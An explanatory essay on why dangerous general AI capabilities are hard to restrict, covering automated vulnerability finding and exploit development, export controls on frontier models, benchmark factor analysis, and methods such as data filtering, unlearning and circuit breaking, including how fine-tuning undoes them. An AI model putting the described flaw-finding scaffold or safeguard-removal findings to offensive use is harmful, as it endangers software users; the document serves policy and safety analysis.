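# Why general AI capabilities are hard to restrict, and what regulators have tried instead

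## What would it mean to restrict a general capability?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer program that performs many distinct tasks, such as writing software, explaining a biology paper and planning a research project. Companies can build the same model into many products. Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as scoring loan applicants, and a regulator could judge them by how well and how fairly they did it. A general-purpose model has no single job to judge, and some of what it can do is dangerous if misused. An obvious response is to restrict only the dangerous capabilities. A capability is something a model can do when a competent person prompts it, equips it with tools and tests it, even if no one ever uses it that way.

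Finding flaws in software is a useful example because much about it is public. Some flaws let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. A person who finds one can repair it or write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held back a general release and first gave the model to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start on repairs.

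### How developers make a general-purpose model

A developer first collects and filters data, much of it from the internet, and then uses it to pretrain the model, a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. For text, the training software hides a word, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Nobody trains the network specifically in chemistry or a programming language. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network builds an internal representation of language to predict the hidden words, and that this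 representation then serves tasks for which nobody trained it.

Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. Developers train it on curated examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. The reward can be automatic when a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests.

After training a model, developers add software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, keep notes, run programs and browse the web. They can also let it work longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute (the computation a trained model uses when it runs) and raises scores on hard tasks. Training alone therefore does not determine what a model can do.

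The scaffold behind the Mythos Preview results was simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. The team ran many copies on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a bug. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old bug that would let an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

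According to the same researchers, Anthropic did not "explicitly train" the model to do this; the ability followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The word "explicitly" leaves open how close Anthropic's coding exercises came to security work, and outsiders cannot tell because developers seldom disclose their training data. The British government's AI Security Institute independently found a large improvement as well. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, while the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

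Because nobody specifies such abilities in advance, developers have to look for them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes advanced models as "grown, not built", and notes that a test can show that a model has an ability, but repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one. Another prompt or a better scaffold may succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups used scaffolding to draw out stronger cyber skills than pre-release tests had measured. Test results also become outdated quickly. On capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking problems, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives a score of 27% for a model from August 2025 and 76% for one from November 2025.

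### Capability, model, product and use

People talking about a "dangerous AI" can easily confuse the capability, the model, the product and the use. In the running example, the capability is finding flaws. The model is the trained network, which has that capability and many others. The product is what a customer can access, which consists of the model plus an interface, filters and terms of access. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built on it. The use is what somebody does with the product, such as checking a hospital's booking system for security flaws or breaking into it.

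Anthropic's current line-up shows how far a product can differ from its model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards in the earlier Fable 5 passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model. Fable 5 customers therefore could not use the model's full flaw-finding ability. Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

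The capability may consist of more than one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, and points out that an attacker needs to do both. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but nearly incapable of developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that exploit development was what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview. A rule that allowed models to find flaws but not to develop exploits would also restrict defenders, who build exploits too. The scaffold described above, for example, used a working demonstration to show that a bug was real.

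A technology is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term to all use of language models in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders both start by identifying a vulnerability. In autumn 2026, OpenAI said that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel of Linux, the widely used operating system (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). A journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website add-on with more than 40,000 users in six hours, and reported it (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026)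 reports that in the same month Google uncovered an AI framework that analyses security patches to generate exploits. A patch shows where the flaw was, which helps attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it.

Defensive and offensive uses can be hard to separate even within a single episode. In August 2026, a defensive review by AI companies drew attention to two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) recounts that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the repair. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that details leaked and attempted exploits surged while defenders were still patching.

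### Where a rule could apply

A government that wanted to keep flaw-finding away from attackers could step in at several points between the chip factory and the break-in.

| Point | What a rule there would restrict | What happens to flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Who may buy or rent specialised chips, and how many | It slows along with every other capability that needs large-scale computing |
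| Training | The size of a training run, or its data and methods | A developer could leave out security material, though general coding skill may bring the ability back |
| Tested capability | What a developer may do once a model passes a set score | The rule catches it if the test draws it out |
| Release | Whether the developer may sell the model or publish its weights | The public goes without, defenders included; the developer still has it |
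| Access | Who may use the model, and for which requests | Vetted defenders keep it; attackers must get past the checks |
| Use | What people may do with the model | Everyone keeps it, and the law punishes break-ins |
| Company | How a developer tests, secures and reports on its models | It continues, under closer watch |

From the first row to the sixth, the rules become more precise and act later. Chips are physical goods that a government can count, and pretraining needs many of them, which is also why some laws use training compute as a trigger. But limits on chips can't separate flaw-finding from translation. Chip controls may also be getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues describe how distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets poorer developers gain much of the stronger model's ability cheaply.

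A rule on how a model is used can name exactly the act it forbids, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the act. An attacker can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and use it offline, where no provider can see the requests.

Release and access lie between these ends, and the United States tried a control on access in June 2026. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a copy of a law firm's note, reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. It calls this the first known American use of export controls on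 a particular frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time). The department later allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that other customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, about three weeks after losing it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls the export controls a "blunt tool", which seems fair because customers lost all use of both models over a worry about one group of tasks.

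### The argument in four steps

The difficulty can be put as an argument.

1. Harmful and beneficial tasks draw on many of the same abilities.
2. Those abilities tend to improve together.
3. A rule meant to prevent harm must pick out the dangerous abilities before the harm occurs.
4. Therefore a narrow rule tends to miss its target, and a broad rule restricts much that is valuable.

If the first premise holds, few abilities are purely harmful, so a rule can forbid little without also restricting useful abilities. If the second holds, an ability that a developer leaves out may develop anyway as a by-product of general training. If the third holds, regulators lack the easiest evidence, which is what somebody actually did. These are tendencies, and each premise could be partly false.

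Premise 1 looks strong in cybersecurity but may be weaker in biology, where Bengio and colleagues say only that "some" of the capabilities that could be misused to develop weapons also help medical research. The practical test is whether a developer can remove or withhold a dangerous ability while keeping the rest.

The evidence so far on premise 2 is mixed. Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them, so a model can be good at one skill and poor at the other. The next model to draw attention closed that gap, without special training according to the researchers. These are one company's models in one field, which is too little evidence to decide whether the premise holds. Statistical work on whether AI capability is one thing or many is more direct evidence, since it compares many models across many tests.

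Premise 3 claims that a regulator has to identify the dangerous ability, and that it has to do so in advance and at the level of the model. The first claim raises the questions of whether a law can define what it wants to limit, whether training compute works as a stand-in, and whether regulators can measure capability well enough to set a threshold. Wang and colleagues reject the second claim. They argue that the features all uses of a model share are technical ones such as its size, so rules on models come out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and that regulators should look to applications and their effects. Asking whether rules should attach to uses or companies instead of models therefore challenges the premise itself. The objection is weakest for attacks that do their damage before anyone can trace them.

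How much the conclusion matters depends on the drawbacks of a broad rule. Carlini and colleagues cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it fails. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to become one too, though they say attackers could have the advantage in the short term. They work for a company that sells such models, and fuzzers are only one case. If they are right, a broad restriction would harm defenders more the longer it lasted, but a short delay that gave them time to patch could be worthwhile. The requirements governments have adopted instead of a cap show how far they have tried to avoid the dilemma. Governments that limited the overall pace of progress would be deliberately accepting a broad rule and its drawbacks, so it is important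 to know whether anyone could verify and sustain such a limit across countries.

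## Is AI capability one thing or many?

If a model's abilities all depend on one underlying ability, no government can restrict one of them while the rest improve. A rule aimed at one ability has a better chance if the abilities are separate skills that developers happen to train at the same time. Researchers have studied this question with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) as the tests, then ask how many separate abilities they need to explain the scores.

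### How the statistics work

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, such as AI models' results on two tests, move together. It is 1 if the scores rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this pattern. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests.

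Principal component analysis is one way to look for such a dimension. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their variance, or spread, as possible. That sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue measures how much variance it captures. Once the tests are on a common scale, each contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for five tests add up to five.

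Suppose every pair of those five tests correlates at 0.73. The first component weights them equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.73 = 3.92, because each test correlates perfectly with itself and at 0.73 with each of the other four. The eigenvalues sum to 5, so the first component captures 3.92 / 5, or about 78%, of the variance. The other four components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and capture about 5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would capture 20%.

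Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that each score combines something the tests share with something specific to that test, including measurement error, and models only the shared part. In the example, a single factor would explain 73% of the variance instead of 78%, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable. Researchers often decide how many components or factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which discards any that are no larger than random data would produce.

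### What the benchmark studies found

Two older studies found that language models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac cautioned that their tests were more alike than those in a full human battery, which may have inflated the result. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance.

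More recent models give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Ninety-six entries had scores on all 12. The average correlation was 0.79, the first component captured 79.4% of the variance, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The sample is less varied than the number of entries suggests, because one model can appear several times at different reasoning settings.

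AI models that rank high on one kind of task tend to rank high on other kinds too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank models and reports a median correlation of 0.73 overall. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

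Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, with the first component capturing only about half the variance. Its benchmarks all dated from 2023 or later and included answering questions about videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. This wider range of tasks probably explains part of the gap. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

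The second component in that analysis was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern, with high scores going to models that were good at carrying out tasks with software and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than their overall level would predict, but that the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

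Other work also finds structure beneath the general factor, though the effects are small. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models. The best was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error in predicting held-out answers was 0.21, against 0.23 for a general factor alone. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one under the methods that worked best, but worse under another family of methods.

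A few tests barely correlate with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern puzzle from human intelligence testing, and the scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the exact number means little, but a general factor summarises only the tests somebody chose to include. None of these studies included a good measure of practical laboratory skill, for example, so they can't show whether that skill would follow the same pattern.

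### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations are the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The index also allows comparisons between old and new models. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark and researchers replace it with a harder one, so old and new models end up with no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked the old and new tests through models scored on both. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

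The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores, so no one decides by hand which benchmarks are hard.

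Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks to rate models, and it requires at least four benchmark scores before rating a model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A highly specialised model can get a low rating despite being excellent in its own field.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture capability and that they chose it for simplicity. It still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors suggest that models have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, as did Google's Gemini models on one that uses images.

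Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep the benchmark difficulties fixed and re-estimate each model's capability from tests in one field. The indices can show that a model is unusually strong in a field for its overall level, but not whether fields progress at the same speed, because the method scales them all to rise at the pace of the general index.

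The single scale in *A Rosetta Stone* fits even less well when the comparison includes people. Most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the one number with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than one did. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the calculation produced a single set of four axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones. The fourth axis may largely reflect which tests went out of use.

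### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that models have become less uniform as developers have tried different methods. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though 58% of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate science. Across those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

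He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using either four or all five of the core tests.

| Period | First component, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
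| September 2024 onwards | 64% (4 models) | too few models |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared then, separating models that excel at searching for a solution, as in competition mathematics, from models that excel at recalling knowledge.

The drop from 92% to 64% is the most striking result but the least well supported, because the 64% figure comes from only four models. Parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four tests, and Krakauer calls the second dimension "suggestive". The drop from 92% to 77% on five tests is slightly better supported, since each figure comes from seven models, but parallel analysis still confirmed only the first component.

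Saturation may also have contributed to the decline. As strong models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't separated. Zhu's 79.4% from mid-2026 shows no continuing collapse, although pooling models of different ages raises that figure. It is plausible that specialisation has increased, but establishing this would require a larger set of recent models and harder tests.

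### Why correlated scores do not show that abilities are inseparable

A benchmark comparison that runs from GPT-2 to the latest Claude will show high correlations between nearly any two tests, because later models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. In neither case does the correlation show that one causes the other.

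Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date predicts. When Krakauer did so, the share of variance explained by the first component on his five tests fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it cut the factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to about 60%.

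Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters. According to Zhu, Kearns later found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

A good deal of correlation remains after these adjustments, but it may not come from a shared ability inside the model. A company with more chips, better data and stronger engineers will tend to build models that score higher on every test that year. Developers also want their models to be good at everything, because customers do. Few have tried to build a frontier model that is excellent at programming and deliberately poor at chemistry, so the leaderboards contain almost no models that would show whether one can be strong at the first and weak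 at the second.

Regulators need to know what happens inside a single model when a developer changes its training, and comparing finished models can't tell them. Someone has to remove or train one ability in a model and check whether the others change.

### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers demand it. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

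Whether a targeted restriction can work depends on whether AI capabilities come from a shared underlying ability or develop separately. If they share an underlying ability, a rule that forbids developers to train models on writing exploits would achieve little, because models would learn to write them anyway once they were good enough at code and reasoning. Only limiting the underlying ability would hold back exploit-writing, and that would hold back medicine and translation too. The same rule could work if capabilities develop separately. Exploit-writing would lag for as long as developers obeyed, while other capabilities could continue to improve.

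The contingent world has drawbacks for regulators too. A developer there could greatly improve one dangerous ability without much change in the model's overall score, so general progress would be a poor warning sign. Regulators also wouldn't benefit where the useful and harmful versions of a skill need the same training, as they often do in security.

Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training exercises for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if general training covered everything. Epoch treats both points as weak evidence, since the specialised exercises might also improve performance elsewhere.

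Mythos Preview fits either explanation. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend on the cybersecurity index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump in one field, but the trend covers only cybersecurity, so it can't show whether the model's other abilities jumped too. A jump in general ability could have caused the result, and Anthropic's researchers attribute the model's cybersecurity skill to general improvement.

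### Does training in one field improve others?

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test, because researchers choose which field to train and can measure the others before and after. Experiments from 2026 show that gains often spread to other fields, though unevenly.

Training on mathematics seems to improve coding more than training on coding improves mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes training small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics answers also made the models better at choosing between programs, but practice on programs brought little improvement in mathematics. *ROSS* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a larger model retrained on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. Extra mathematics training raised every score measured outside mathematics, while extra coding training barely changed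 the mathematics average, which rose from 74.2 to 75.0.

Training in one field can also damage another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science lost 12.9 points on science after it was then trained on mathematics. When the mathematics training came first, the final science score was 2.5 points higher than with science training alone. Logic and puzzle scores responded much less to training in other fields. The paper suggests this may be because pretraining data contains little logic and puzzle material, so a model has to practise it specifically.

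These results are hard to reconcile with a strictly deep world, in which improving one ability could never reduce another. The evidence doesn't fit a strictly contingent world either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics problems with training on ordinary chat prompts, where a second model scores the answers. The chat training improved mathematics and coding almost as much as the mathematics training did. A likely reason is that the base model had already acquired much of the skill in pretraining, and either kind of reinforcement learning brought it out.

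*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examines longer tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese coding model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. One of these required several hours of work, far longer than anything in the training. They concluded that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and that training had taught it "a way of finishing work." That persistence would help an attacker working through a network as much as an engineer completing a project.

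Several of the experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and the fields studied were closely related, such as mathematics, code and science. None tested whether ordinary training improves a specifically dangerous skill. The results still suggest where leaving out a field's training exercises is most likely to work. This will probably achieve little if the model has already learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and learns to persist from other exercises. It has a better chance in fields that are rare in the pretraining data, as logic puzzles appear to be.

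## Can a dangerous ability be removed or withheld while the rest is kept?

The most direct way to test whether a dangerous ability can be separated from the rest is to remove it from a model and see what else changes. Developers can filter the data before training, confine dangerous knowledge during training to a part of the network that they can delete, or train the finished model to lose the ability. They can also leave the ability in place and restrict who may use it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with the cyber skills of their strongest models.

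### Filtering the training data

A model can't recall facts that were missing from its training data. The hard part is finding the dangerous documents among the hundreds of millions or more in a pretraining dataset. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-stage filter for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The first stage checked each document for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A classifier, here a small language model trained to sort texts, then separated dangerous material from ordinary biology in the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

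The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training data they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either the full data or a filtered version.

They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, which experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

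The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they tested harmless biology only with high-school and college material, and left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Medical researchers would be most likely to notice the missing knowledge in those two subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about how its absence would affect them.

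The removal lasted fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the kind of text the filter had taken out, and the models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times what methods applied after training had withstood, though the researchers concede that it is still a small amount of training in absolute terms. They suspect that anyone trying to restore the knowledge would have more trouble getting good specialised data than getting computing power.

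Anthropic ran a similar experiment and got a weaker result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell by a third. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. Stricter filtering mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

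The two results may differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, while Anthropic chose a setting that didn't lower scores on harmless tasks. Anthropic's model also had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and filtering removed only a third of it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore that third.

One of the researchers' failures shows how hard it is to specify which material to remove. They built six kinds of classifier and tested them on artificial documents written by language models. A large model that followed written instructions about what counted as harmful performed best. But when they added a version of it to the real filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions. Real web pages probably differ from the artificial ones, and the researchers also suggest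 that harm is too nuanced to capture in simple instructions.

Companies use data filtering, but outsiders know little about how well it works. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large developers have the resources to filter data but keep their pretraining secret.

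A further limit of filtering is that it seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Some models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text were less resistant to misuse than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues think facts and tendencies differ because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

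The other limit is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract at hand. The filtered models also did well when they had the abstract. Filtering therefore offers less protection in a product that can search the web. The researchers reply that a person could run the same search without the model, which would then add little. That argument is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for papers the person couldn't understand or combine without help.

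### Confining knowledge to a removable part

In ordinary training, every document slightly changes weights throughout the network, so what a model learns about viruses is mixed in with what it learns about grammar and arithmetic. A developer can try to prevent this by updating only a reserved set of weights when training on documents labeled "dangerous", and only the remaining weights when training on other documents. The developer can later delete the reserved weights from the public version and keep them in a version for approved users, so that one expensive training run produces both.

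This approach needs the same labels as filtering, so it has the same problem of deciding which documents are dangerous. It also assumes that the ability depends on a limited body of knowledge. Deleting the reserved weights would do little to remove an ability that the rest of the network could derive from other knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement with a similar effect. A company could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. The filtered model's ability to use documents it is given, which is a weakness in other settings, would then be useful. This works only while the company controls both the model and the database.

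### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a new training run whenever a developer changes its mind about what is dangerous. Unlearning takes less computation because it starts from a finished model. Some methods reverse the usual training process, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting dangerous texts. Others try to find the part of the network that stores the knowledge and alter it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which adds small trainable components at several points in the network. The developer trains these components to scramble the network's internal activity for dangerous text and leave it unchanged for harmless text.

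On tests without tampering, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and had a similarly small effect on general abilities. It also made models worse at using dangerous information from a supplied document, which filtering could not do. Models given both treatments were the most resistant overall, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

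Businesses often train a model further to adapt it to their work, and further training on unrelated text quickly undid most of the protection from circuit breaking alone. O'Brien and colleagues report that outside researchers have undone other methods of this kind within several hundred training steps. Chen and colleagues say of unlearning in general that the knowledge often remains recoverable or useful abilities suffer.

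These methods probably block access to the knowledge without removing it from the weights. A regulator who tested such a model could conclude from a low score that it lacked the ability, even though a competent person could still get the model to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the risky biology papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the field from the false papers to guess well.

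### Knowledge and skill

These experiments suggest the hypothesis that developers can filter out abilities that depend on specific knowledge, such as parts of biology, but not abilities that depend on general skill, such as finding flaws in software.

The cyber half of the hypothesis looks plausible, since Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general improvement. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. They also tested models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking complete control of the program's execution. Claude Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

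Many of the flaws it found were also previously unknown, so no description of them could have been in the training data. One, in the widely used video-processing program FFmpeg, was 16 years old. FFmpeg numbered the pieces of each video frame with a counter that could grow without limit, but stored the numbers in a table that could hold values only up to 65,535. It also used 65,535 to mean "empty", so a frame with enough pieces would make it mistake an empty entry for a real one. Noticing this takes careful reading and an understanding of how programs store numbers. If a developer removed that understanding, the model would no longer be useful for coding.

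Turning a flaw into a working attack may depend more on specialised knowledge. Carlini and colleagues describe exploits that used established, named techniques, and a developer could in principle filter out the literature on them. Neither of the filtering experiments above included security material, so the claim that filtering would fail here is inferred from how the ability arose. The claim gets some support from OpenAI, which says that GPT-6 Astra, another general model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 78.5% for an earlier model.

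The biology half of the hypothesis is less secure than the filtering results suggest. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows facts, but recent general models can also do biological work. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The task was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from a biotechnology company. The models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic points out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

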